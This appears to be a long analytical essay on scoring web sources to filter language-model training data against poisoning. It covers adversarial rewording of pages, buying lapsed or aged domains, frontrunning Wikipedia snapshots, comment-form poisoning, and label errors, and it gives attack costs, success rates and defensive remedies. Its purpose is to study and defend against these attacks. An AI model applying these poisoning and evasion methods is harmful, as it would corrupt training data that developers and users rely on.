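The owner fully controls the text, which was the more durable signal in *CrediBench*. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested eight published attack methods on four credibility classifiers to measure how easily small changes can fool them. One of their four tasks was to recognise articles from strongly partisan news sources, with labels based on the publisher, much as a source scorer's would be.

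The attacks work by trial and error. The attacker submits slightly different versions of a text, checks the classifier's confidence score for each one, and keeps the changes that help. In one propaganda test, replacing "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a sentence was enough to evade a classifier that had labeled the original as propaganda with 95% confidence. The attack took 26 attempts to find this change.

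The most effective attack changed an average of 90% of the four classifiers' decisions on partisan news. It needed about 910 attempts per article and left 97% of the characters unchanged. Przybyła and colleagues also read 80 of the most successful rewrites of texts used to test a weak classifier, and judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning. In most of the news articles, only a few unimportant sentences were affected. An attacker could presumably keep a poisoned document's trigger or false claim and change the sentences around it.

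Larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. The researchers scored each attack from 0 to 1, with higher scores for attacks that changed the classifier's decision while altering the text very little. The table shows the highest score among attacks that tried to pass off non-credible text as credible. BERT is an older and much smaller language model than Gemma 7B, which dates from 2024.

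| Task | Against BERT | Against Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Gemma 7B was much harder to fool on partisan news, where the attack also needed three times as many attempts, but easier to fool on the other three tasks. These results show no clear trend, so classifiers built on today's models might do better or worse.

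A developer can make such attacks harder by keeping the scorer private. The attacker then gets no confidence scores, and may be unable to tell whether a page was accepted unless the developer publishes the corpus. Open projects that release their filters can't keep the scorer private. Przybyła and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the training data can train a substitute classifier and practise the attack on it.

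If a classifier scores a whole site from a few of its pages, the site's owner doesn't need to disguise poisoned pages that are unlikely to be sampled. *CrediBench* takes its text features from six documents per domain. If 1% of a large site's pages are poisoned and the six are chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about 6%.

### Buying an old domain or using someone else's

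A domain's registration details look harder to fake than prose. In *Less is More*, Hajaj, Hason and colleagues (2020) examined nine features that detectors of malicious domains commonly use, using data from 5,345 harmless addresses and 1,356 malicious ones. They varied each feature in turn over its possible range to see whether a trained detector would still recognise the malicious domains.

Several features gave little protection because attackers can easily change them. An attacker can choose a longer or shorter domain name, or one with a more ordinary mix of letters, and can add server addresses in several countries with a few DNS records. The attacker also decides how long other computers should store the domain's address, so variation in that setting is easy to fake.

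Age was more useful, with harmless domains having an average registered lifetime of 11.0 years, compared with 6.8 for malicious ones. Hajaj and colleagues rated the feature "semi-robust" because an attacker can fake it only by finding and buying an old domain, which they call slow and expensive. Someone poisoning a training corpus may still be willing to do this, because they may need only a few domains that survive until the next crawl, whereas a phishing gang must keep replacing domains that security companies block.

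Cooperation from a reputable site can help an attacker even more. Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *WEBGRAPH* with ad blockers, whose opponents have been adapting to them for years. They targeted AdGraph, a classifier that identifies advertising and tracking files on a web page by each file's address and its connections to everything else the page loads.

When trackers randomly changed their own web addresses, 8.7% of those AdGraph had previously caught evaded it, but 96.6% did when the host site let them use an address under its own domain, as some sites already did. Two of AdGraph's three most important features depended on whether a file came from the host or from another company, so an address under the host's domain made a tracker look like part of the site.

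Siby and colleagues tested files on web pages, not sources of training text. But if a source scorer gives every page on a registered domain the same score, an attacker could evade it in the same way, by putting a hostile page at an address on a reputable domain without changing the page's text.

### Using features that are costly to fake

The obvious remedy is to drop the features that an attacker can easily change. Hajaj and colleagues kept four of the original nine and added four of their own. Two of the new features rate the countries and networks that a page communicates with, according to how many malicious pages also use them. The other two are the number of recorded changes to the domain's server settings and the length of time its security certificate remains valid.

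The detector with all eight features had an F1 score of 98.4%, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The effect of dropping the cheap features is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that F1 rose from 92.9% to 95.8% when the number of features was cut from nine to four, but its main text gives 88.8% for the reduced set.

The new features have weaknesses too. Hajaj and colleagues argue that obtaining a certificate would expose an attacker's identity, but free services now issue certificates to anyone who can show control of the domain. An attacker can also move to a hosting company with a better reputation. An honest site scores lower if it is hosted on a network or in a country that many malicious sites also use. Hajaj and colleagues tested changes to one feature at a time, but a real attacker can change several together.

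Siby and colleagues had the more promising idea of looking for behaviour that the attacker cannot give up. A tracker has to store an identifier in the visitor's browser and often shares it with other companies. Their own classifier, WebGraph, records these actions and ignores the contents of web addresses. This cut the evasion rate from nearly 100% to about 8%, even when the host site cooperated with the tracker.

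The protection came at a price on ordinary pages, where nobody was trying to evade the classifier:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Flagged files that were really ads or trackers | Ads and trackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph, all features | 92.3% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| AdGraph without content features | 80.2% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| WebGraph, all features | 94.3% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| WebGraph without content features | 86.9% | 80.6% | 90.0% |

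Without the content features, about 194 of every 1,000 files that WebGraph flagged were false positives, compared with 78 when it used all its features. A developer who filtered training data without such features would see a similar increase in discarded honest sites on every crawl, even when no one was attacking.

It is also harder to identify behaviour that a poisoner cannot avoid. The poisoned text has to reach the corpus and teach the model something, but Graf and colleagues' false preferences and Hu and colleagues' notes about software fixes look like ordinary writing, and publishing them leaves no trace as distinctive as a tracker's identifier.

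Features that depend on other people, such as links from checked sites and expert ratings, are the hardest for a site owner to fake, but new sites have few of either. *CrediBench* also suggests that relying on links alone would make a scorer much less accurate. Without text, accuracy for one month fell from 83.6% to 68.9%, and the links-only model failed when the month changed. But an attacker can rewrite the text that made the scorer useful on ordinary sites.

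## Label errors: what a supervised scorer inherits

An attacker who rewords a page has to find wording that a trained scorer accepts. But if raters mislabelled similar sites before training, the scorer may accept the page unchanged. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong, but even more on whether the mislabelled sites have something in common.

### Random errors

Let p be the true probability that a source with certain features is bad, so a high p means low trust. Suppose raters wrongly label a share a of good sources as bad and a share m of bad sources as good, and that these shares are the same for every kind of source. A source can then get a "bad" label in two ways. Either it is bad (probability p) and the raters catch it (1 − m), or it is good (1 − p) and the raters make a mistake (a). The probability of a "bad" label is therefore

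q = (1 − m)·p + a·(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − m)·p.

A scorer trained on enough of these labels learns q instead of p. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a more general version that allows error rates to differ between sources.

If a = 0.05 and m = 0.30, q is 0.05 for a source that is certainly good and only 0.70 for one that is certainly bad. The sources stay in the same order, because q rises with p whenever a + m is below 1. If a + m equals 1, every source gets the same value and the labels are useless. If a + m is above 1, the order reverses.

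A fixed cut-off no longer drops the sources the developer intended. With these error rates, a developer who drops every source scored above 0.5 drops only those with p above 0.69, and a cut-off of 0.8 would drop nothing. If the developer knows a and m, they can recover the true value with p = (q − a)/(1 − a − m).

Random errors also make labels less informative. The measured difference in p between any two groups of sources shrinks to 65% of its true size, so the developer needs roughly 2.4 times as many labels to detect it. When bad sources are rare, most "bad" labels are wrong. Among 10,000 sources of which 100 are bad, the raters would correctly label 70 as bad and wrongly label 495 as bad, so about 88% of the "bad" labels would be wrong.

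### Errors that follow a source's features

Raters' mistakes are seldom random, since they are more likely to trust a polished site than a clumsy one. Suppose raters miss 60% of bad polished sites but never label a good one bad, while among clumsy sites they catch every bad one and mislabel 10% of the good ones. A polished site with probability p = 0.8 of being bad is then labeled bad with probability q = 0.32, while a clumsy site with p = 0.4 gets q = 0.46. The scorer ranks the clumsy site as riskier, although the polished one is twice as likely to be bad. In each group, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than 1, which preserves the order within a group but not between groups.

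Menon and colleagues identify two conditions under which feature-dependent errors do less harm. One is that a given source's label is equally likely to be wrong whether the source is good or bad. If that error rate is f, and f is below one half, then

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2f)·(p − 0.5),

so p and q always fall on the same side of 0.5. Any other cut-off t has to move to t + f·(1 − 2t). A cut-off of 0.1 becomes 0.14 for sources with f = 0.05 and 0.26 for those with f = 0.20, so the developer would need to know how error-prone the labels are for each kind of source. Poison is also unlikely to meet the condition, because raters overlook a hidden attack far more easily than they invent one.

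The other condition is that raters make most of their mistakes on borderline sources and few on clear ones. These mistakes then leave the ranking unchanged, given a further restriction on how the two error rates differ. Honest raters who struggle with hard cases might well err this way. But almost all raters can label a well-disguised hostile site "good" even when the full evidence shows it is clearly bad.

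### A perfect result on the wrong labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled sources, of which 100 are bad. Thirty of the bad ones look professional, and the raters labelled all 30 as good. A scorer that matches every label flags the other 70. Its recall is 100% (70/70) when measured against the labels, but its true recall is 70% (70/100).

Testing on held-out sources does not expose the problem, because their labels contain the same mistakes. These mistakes can also make a developer reject a better scorer. Suppose a second scorer flags the same 70 sources and 20 of the 30 disguised ones. Its true recall is 90%. Measured against the labels, its recall is still 100%, but it appears to have 20 false positives, so the developer would probably keep the first scorer.

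Recall measured against the raters' labels also stays the same as attackers adapt. If every new hostile site looks professional and raters keep labelling such sites as good, measured recall remains perfect even though true recall on the new sites falls to zero.

### Raters who disagree, and raters who agree

*CrediBench*'s first test used news-site scores from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of ratings of news domains, each on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The correlation between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The raters mostly agreed on which sites were better than others.

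The raters agreed much less on the values. NewsGuard has treated ratings below 0.60 as a failure to meet basic standards. Professional fact-checkers put 80% of the domains they rated below that line, compared with 29% for the company Ad Fontes Media. Part of the gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 were hyperpartisan or fake. But raters also scored the same sites differently. NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.58. The left-wing site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. If a developer split each set of ratings into good and bad labels at 0.60, scorers trained on different sets would classify such sites differently.

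One of the six sets, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave its 1,388 domains a 0 and treated the other 10,132 as reliable, giving them a 1. As a result, an unlisted site called What Does It Mean got a 1, although the fact-checkers had rated it 0.00.

Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one score per domain, which corrected that error and gave the site 0.15. But most of the ratings were missing, so they first trained a model to predict each rater's missing ratings from the others. They produced several filled-in versions and used the one in which the raters agreed most. A scorer trained on the combined scores therefore learns partly from another model's guesses, and the filled-in data may overstate how much the raters agreed.

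Combining ratings cancels only the errors that raters make independently. The Iffy index's entries come from Media Bias/Fact Check's low ratings, and another of the six sets compiles lists made by other organisations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by all the raters remains in the combined score. All six sets are based on standards such as accuracy, transparency and bias. If a reputable-looking site held text meant to change a language model, the raters might all have missed it, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that the site was trustworthy.

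### Labels that are out of date

A correct label can become wrong when a site changes hands or editors. *CRED-1*, which Loth and colleagues built in February 2026, takes some of its labels from OpenSources, a list compiled in 2016. OpenSources supplied 825 of the 2,672 domains, and 632 of those, nearly a quarter of the dataset, do not appear on the dataset's other source list. If 5% of such sites changed character each year, about 40% of the labels would be out of date after ten years.

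Ratings can also be older than the pages they describe. Lin and colleagues collected several of their rating sets in late 2022, and Kondrup and colleagues used the combined scores as ground truth for domains crawled in late 2024. The training data might therefore pair a site's new text with its old label. If someone had bought a reputable domain between those dates and filled it with hostile pages, the scorer would learn to rate such pages as trustworthy.

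A label can also be newer than the crawl. *URL-Phish* (2026), a dataset of phishing and harmless web addresses, contains phishing reports from November 2024 to September 2025. Kondrup and colleagues used an earlier version, so the exact overlap with their crawls is unclear. But a domain reported in September 2025 may have had an honest owner, or been unregistered, a year earlier. A developer should therefore record the date of each label and match it to a crawl from the same period.

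### One label for every page

Even an up-to-date label can be wrong for many of a site's documents. Lin and colleagues note that rating a whole domain assumes all its content is of the same quality, which is rarely if ever true. Unreliable sites often republish accurate articles from agencies such as the Associated Press, and a site that deserves its good rating can publish something misleading.

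A domain's label sometimes starts as judgements on individual pages. *CrediBench*'s credible-or-not test uses CrediNet's *DomainRel*, a set of labels that merges several public lists, one of which labels individual web addresses. CrediNet converted these into domain labels by averaging the labels of all the listed addresses on each domain, then used a cut-off of 0.5 to classify the domain as reliable or unreliable.

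A platform's label depends on which of its pages people happened to report. Suppose the list contains ten pages from a blogging platform, six harmless and four used for phishing. The average is 0.6, so the platform counts as reliable and the phishing pages inherit that label. If the list contained only one of the platform's phishing pages and nothing else from it, the whole platform would count as unreliable.

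### Labels for something else

Developers lack labels for poison, so they use proxy labels for something related, such as reputation. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, for example, gives the highest possible score to the domains of 892 universities because those universities appear in a ranking of academic excellence. That is reasonable for research published by the university, but the ranking provides no evidence about a student's personal page or a neglected server on the same domain.

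*CrediBench*'s labels are mostly about phishing. The table groups the lists by type, counting a domain again each time it appears on another list.

| Type of list | Unreliable | Reliable | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 332,894 | 316,358 | 94.2% |
| Malware | 31,540 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 2,221 | 2,597 | 0.7% |
| Wikipedia's source ratings | 1,029 | 2,906 | 0.6% |

The final set contains 662,557 domains, presumably because some appear on several lists. Nearly half of the entries in the phishing datasets are harmless sites included for comparison, and the choice of these sites affects what the scorer learns. In *URL-Phish*, the harmless addresses come from a registry of research organisations, while the phishing addresses come from PhishTank, which collects reports from the public. A model can separate the two groups by learning what a university website looks like.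 A hobbyist's router guide belongs to neither group, so its score would depend on which group it resembled.

Kondrup and colleagues tested whether one type of label can replace another. They trained a scorer on each type separately and tested it on the full mixture:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|
| Misinformation only | 47.1% |
| Phishing only | 76.4% |
| All types | 77.4% |

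The scorer trained on misinformation labels apparently learned nothing useful for the mixture. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 32.0%. A scorer that put every domain in one class and was right 47.1% of the time would have an F1 of 64% for that class and 0 for the other, which also averages to 32.0%. Reliable domains are the smaller class in the label set, so the scorer probably classified nearly every domain as reliable.

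The test set is also mostly phishing data, so the high figure for phishing labels does not show that a scorer trained on them can recognise misinformation, let alone poison. Phishing and misinformation rarely overlap, as the near-absence of Google warnings in *CRED-1* showed. The phishing datasets also had about 135 times as many entries as the misinformation datasets, which makes the comparison unfair to the misinformation labels. A better test would use training sets of equal size and report the results for each type of domain separately.

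The 77.4% accuracy with all types of label is about six points lower than the combined model's accuracy in the main results, and Kondrup and colleagues do not explain the difference. They left the malware domains out of the transfer test, but those make up less than 5% of the labelled set. Even if the main model had classified them all correctly, removing them would have lowered its accuracy by less than one point. Some other difference between the two experiments must account for most of the gap, so the transfer results are best compared only with one another.

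Quality labels have long been proxies. The developers of GPT-3 filtered web pages with a classifier that preferred text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested a reproduction of this filter on articles from US high school newspapers. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was larger and in a wealthier, better educated and more urban area. The ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which heavy filtering with this kind of classifier made the trained models worse at downstream tasks.

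Text that newer filters rate as high quality can still be unsafe, as Graf and colleagues' planted comments showed. A source scorer trained on quality labels would probably rank a hostile site written in the preferred style above an honest site whose writers use English that the filter scores poorly.

### How missed poison becomes a clean label

A developer who runs a scorer for several years will be tempted to train the next version on the sources the current one has scored. If the developer labels every rejected source as bad and every accepted source as good, the 30 disguised sites in the earlier example enter the new training set as good sources, and the next scorer learns to accept sites like them.

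The loop gets worse if attackers notice which sites the scorer misses. Suppose 80 of next year's 100 hostile sites look professional. The scorer catches the other 20, and the developer records the 80 as clean. True recall has fallen from 70% to 20%, but recall measured against the developer's own records is still 100%. The loop cannot correct this error, because the labels used to test the scorer come from its own decisions.

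The scorer can also make the opposite error and reject an honest site. The developer then stops collecting the site's pages and never gathers the evidence that would clear it. The next scorer learns from that rejection as if a person had confirmed it.

To break the loop, the developer has to record a source as "accepted, not checked" until there is independent evidence about it. Most sources would stay in that category permanently. An attack traced to the source's documents would provide such evidence, but an absence of incidents would not, because a backdoor can lie dormant.

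### Planted and disputed labels

An attacker who can influence a list can create these errors on purpose. Training on the list assumes that the people who label sources make only honest mistakes. Influencing a list can be easy when it depends on volunteers. For example, anyone can take part in Wikipedia editors' discussions of which sources are reliable, and anyone can report an address to PhishTank.

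When the two lists behind *CRED-1* disagree, the site gets the worse category, so an attacker can lower a site's score more easily than raise it. The "mixed" site from the earlier calculation, which scored 0.487, would fall to 0.112 if it were falsely labeled "fake" on either list. To raise a bad site's score, the attacker would have to change its category on every list that includes it. Loth and colleagues did not test either kind of manipulation.

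Averaging has the opposite weakness. In the address list that CrediNet converted to domain labels, a domain with a phishing page can still be labeled harmless if it has enough harmless pages. Averaging across raters limits how far any one rater can move the score, but several careless or friendly raters can then outweigh the one who found the problem.

A scorer generalises from its labels, so planted labels can also affect the scores of sites that never appear on any list. This is data poisoning aimed at the scorer instead of the language model. It could take only a few planted labels if the planted sites share a rare feature, because few other labels would contradict them.

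Lists still need a way to correct honest mistakes, so a developer cannot ignore disputes. When someone disputes a label, the developer should check the site again rather than rely on the number of complaints, which may only reflect how well somebody organised them. The developer should also record where each label came from. *DomainRel* comes with a second file that shows which list supplied each label. If one list turns out to have been manipulated, the developer can remove its labels and keep the rest.

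### Finding errors by prediction

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find wrong labels without having any correct ones for comparison. The idea is that a model trained on mostly correct labels will often disagree with the wrong ones. Applied to sources, the method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled sources into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that a source's own label cannot influence its prediction.
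2. For each label, find the average probability that the model gives to that label among the sources that have it. Suppose this is 0.90 for "good" and 0.70 for "bad".
3. Count a source as truly bad if its predicted probability of being bad is at least 0.70, and as truly good if its probability of being good is at least 0.90, whatever its label. Leave sources that reach neither threshold out of the count.
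4. Scale the counts to match the number of sources with each label.
5. Remove the likely errors and train the scorer again, adjusting the weight of each class for the examples removed.

Separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident about one class than another. Suppose raters labelled 900 sources as good and 100 as bad. Of those labelled good, the method confidently counts 600 as good and 20 as bad. Of those labelled bad, it counts 60 as bad and 15 as good. Scaling these counts to the size of each group gives estimates of 871 good and 29 bad sources in the first group, and 80 bad and 20 good in the second. That suggests that raters missed 29 of 109 bad sources, so m is about 27%, and wrongly labelled 20 of 891 good sources as bad, so a is about 2%.

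Northcutt and colleagues trained models on the cleaned data, though their main tests used images. Their method beat seven others on a standard set of small images with wrong labels, and cleaning the much larger ImageNet collection moderately improved the accuracy of models trained on it.

The method assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, so it cannot be relied on to find the 30 disguised sites. Every professional-looking site in the training data is labeled "good", including the hostile ones. The model therefore predicts "good" for all of them with high confidence, and its predictions match the wrong labels. If raters had missed only three of the 30, the model could have learned from the other 27 how disguised sites differ from good ones, and the method might have found the three.

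Confident learning can also flag the wrong examples. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied it to a set of images that many people had labelled, and the errors it found did not match the ones people recognised. In a source scorer's training data, an honest site with unusual features might look like a label error. If the developer removes it automatically, the next scorer will have even fewer examples of unusual honest sites.

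### Correcting the loss

Instead of removing suspect labels, a developer can change how the scorer learns from them. Training normally tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. As Menon and colleagues recount, Natarajan and others showed in 2013 how to adjust any loss for known error rates. Let B be the loss if the source is bad and G the loss if it is good. For a source labelled bad, the corrected loss is

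[(1 − a)·B − m·G] / (1 − a − m),

and for a source labelled good, it is

[(1 − m)·G − a·B] / (1 − a − m).

Averaged over the labelling errors, the corrected losses equal the losses that the true labels would have given. The scorer is then trained to estimate p instead of q, although the correction makes training noisier when a + m is close to 1.

This correction works for random errors if the developer has good estimates of a and m, but not for the disguised sites. The raters missed 30% of bad sources overall, so the developer might use m = 0.3. But the raters caught every ordinary-looking bad site and missed every professional-looking one, so for the professional-looking group, m = 1 and a = 0. The denominator is then zero, and no correction can recover the truth because the labels in that group contain no information about it.

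### More raters and random audits

Additional raters help if they make different mistakes. If three raters each miss 10% of bad sites independently, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. But if all three overlook the same kind of disguise, the majority vote will too, and adding more raters with the same blind spot won't help.

When raters make the same mistakes, their agreement can make the labels look better than they are. A common way to clean labels is to discard the items on which raters disagree, as Khurana and colleagues did. This removes many visible mistakes but keeps every mistake the raters shared. It also removes difficult cases, which makes the scorer's test easier than real use. Raters are more useful if they work from different evidence. For instance, one could read the pages while another investigates the site's owner.

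Of these remedies, only a random audit can reveal an error shared by all the original raters. The developer draws sources at random, including ones the scorer accepted and nobody questioned, and investigates them much more thoroughly than the raters did. In the example, 30 of the 930 sources that the raters labelled good are bad. An audit of 50 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the 30, and an audit of 100 about 97%.

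A developer can also use an audit to estimate true recall. If three of 100 audited sources are bad, the developer can expect about 28 bad sources among all 930. Adding the 70 that the scorer caught gives about 98 bad sources and a recall of about 71%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases. The number of hidden bad sources could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 79, which puts recall between 47% and 92%.

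Poisoned sources are probably much rarer on the real web. If one accepted source in 10,000 is bad, the developer would need about 30,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding one. If the developer checks 300 sources and finds no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 5,300 of the 530,000 hosts in Ostendorff's sample. Auditing more sources from groups where errors seem likely, such as domains that recently changed owner, would find more cases for the same effort, but the developer must then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall rate.

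The auditors also need evidence that the original raters lacked. They could look for a change of owner, read all of a small site instead of six pages, or train a small model on the site's text and test what it learned. An auditor who only reads the same well-written pages will probably label the 30 sites as good again, and the developer will take the audit as confirmation of the original labels.

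## When a trusted source carries an attacker's text

Even if raters labelled every site correctly and the scorer learned those labels perfectly, poisoned text could still get in, because a score is attached to a name, such as a domain, and control of the text under that name can change or be shared. An attacker can buy the name, alter the text under it for a few minutes, post where the owner lets visitors write, or get a more trusted source to repeat their text.

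### Buying a lapsed domain

People rent domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner also gets the links that point to the domain and its place on any list that includes it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this risk for image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. The maintainer sees each image once, and every user downloads it again, perhaps years later. If someone else has registered the domain in between, the user may get a different file from the same address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

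In 2022, researchers checked ten image datasets for links to expired domains. Those domains had hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, 1.51% of those in COYO-700M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, the oldest dataset. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) for $60 a year. Some of COYO-700M's domains had already expired when it was released, because collecting its images had taken nearly a year. On release day, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

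To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on their own poisoned copy of LAION-400M. They tested two kinds of attack, with a budget of $1,000 for each kind to buy domains. They could not change any captions, so they relied on ones that already suited the attack. They ran ten attacks of each kind, all in a single training run, and each attack used 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset. The first kind aimed to make the model give a chosen picture the attacker's label, and it succeeded in six of ten cases. The second kind aimed to make a safety filter that uses CLIP flag a harmless picture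 as unsafe, and it succeeded in nine of ten.

Carlini and colleagues reached the $60 figure by looking for the domains that offered the most images per dollar, in datasets that treated every listed address alike. A lapsed domain with a high source score, such as one with many links from universities, would probably cost more.

The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. They found nothing that looked malicious in a sample from LAION-400M.

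### What hashes cost when pages change

If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each image, a user's software can discard any image that changed after the maintainer hashed it, but the hash won't reveal an image that was already poisoned.

A cryptographic hash check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Websites had re-encoded, resized or otherwise altered the other 1.8 million, about 62% of those still online. Nearly all of these mismatches were false positives, since the search for attacks on CC3M had found almost nothing suspicious. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

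After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, those of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added optional hash checking to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and LAION-400M's maintainers made theirs optional because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no weakness in those checks. The researchers agreed, but replied that practically every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Two older face datasets did publish hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

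If a corpus contains the text itself, buying a domain later doesn't change existing copies. But the next crawl will collect the new owner's pages under the old owner's score, and hashes can't prevent this because a crawler is supposed to collect new text. The scorer should reset a site's track record when the site changes hands. Under the beta formula, resetting would lower the score of a site with 98 clean documents from 0.99 to 0.5.

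Domain registration records can reveal some sales. But Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners, when the existing owners had only let their registration lapse. A scorer that automatically restarted a domain's reputation record whenever its registration suggested a new owner would penalise such owners. It could also miss the sale of a company whose domain registration stays the same.

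### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Some attackers need control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and offers them regular snapshots instead. An attacker can edit an article shortly before the snapshot process copies it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia's high score is partly due to editors who correct such changes, but if they undo this one after the copy is made, the snapshot still contains the attacker's text.

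At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English articles into a snapshot twice a month, in a fixed order, over nearly a day. From public records, the researchers could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour of their best estimate of the true time. They also found that about 32% of reverted edits over an 18-month period had lasted more than an hour. From these results, they estimated that if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every article, 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to poison 250 articles.

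Carlini and colleagues made no edits. Their estimate doesn't include the effects of limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious accounts, which would make the attack harder. They also assumed one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again or choose articles that few people watch. The reversion times include those for crude vandalism, and a plausible false sentence might last longer.

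The researchers examined Wikipedia editions in 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. Success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copy is easier to predict. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, which increases their exposure.

The researchers proposed two fixes. One is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so they would usually revert a bad edit before its article was copied, and about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. The other is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors had reverted about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the delay would cut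 the number of bad edits in the snapshot to about a fifth. Neither fix removes an edit that nobody notices, and an attacker with many accounts could keep putting an edit back.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has since changed how it produces these files. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page lists monthly snapshots and directs users to a new type of export. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker, describes moving the exports to a new system. The 6.5% estimate applies to the old process, and somebody would have to repeat the measurements to find out how exposed the new one is.

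Developers can apply a delay themselves without waiting for Wikimedia to adopt one. They can use an article's edit history to find the latest version that stood for at least a day before anyone changed it. This gives them slightly older text, which matters little for most articles.

### Comments on other people's pages

On many sites, a visitor can add text without the owner's help, through a comment form. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this text could reach a training corpus, using a calculation they call HalfLife:

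P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In downloaded copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging about 38 words. The software that turns pages into plain text kept 71.9% of these. They then ran the text through the filters used for Dolma 3. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language rules 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% overall. The final result is

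0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach the full 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment system.

A more realistic attacker would post only on pages with comments. Each comment would then have about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of entering the corpus, so getting 250 poisoned documents in would take about 6,300 successful posts. Posting successfully may be the hard part. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall estimate to about 0.03%. The researchers also couldn't see whether sites blocked automated posts.

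The filters removed most of the pages whether or not they contained poison. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with poisoned ones. The filters judge a page as a whole, so a short comment changes little. When the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments to help them get through, the pass rate did not significantly increase.

Advertisements proved much less useful to attackers, although they also let outsiders put content on a page. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's copies of web pages and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because a browser normally fetches the advertisement only when somebody opens the page.

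### What the comments did to trained models

In a separate experiment from the survival test, Graf and colleagues trained models on the planted preferences, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed in a chosen amount of poison instead of using the comments that had passed the filters. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did, before and after instruction tuning on clean data. Poison rates are shares of training tokens.

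| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the largest model shifted by 11 points with very little poisoned data. After tuning, the shift was two or three points at either poisoning rate, which could be noise because the test used only 20 texts for each pair of companies.

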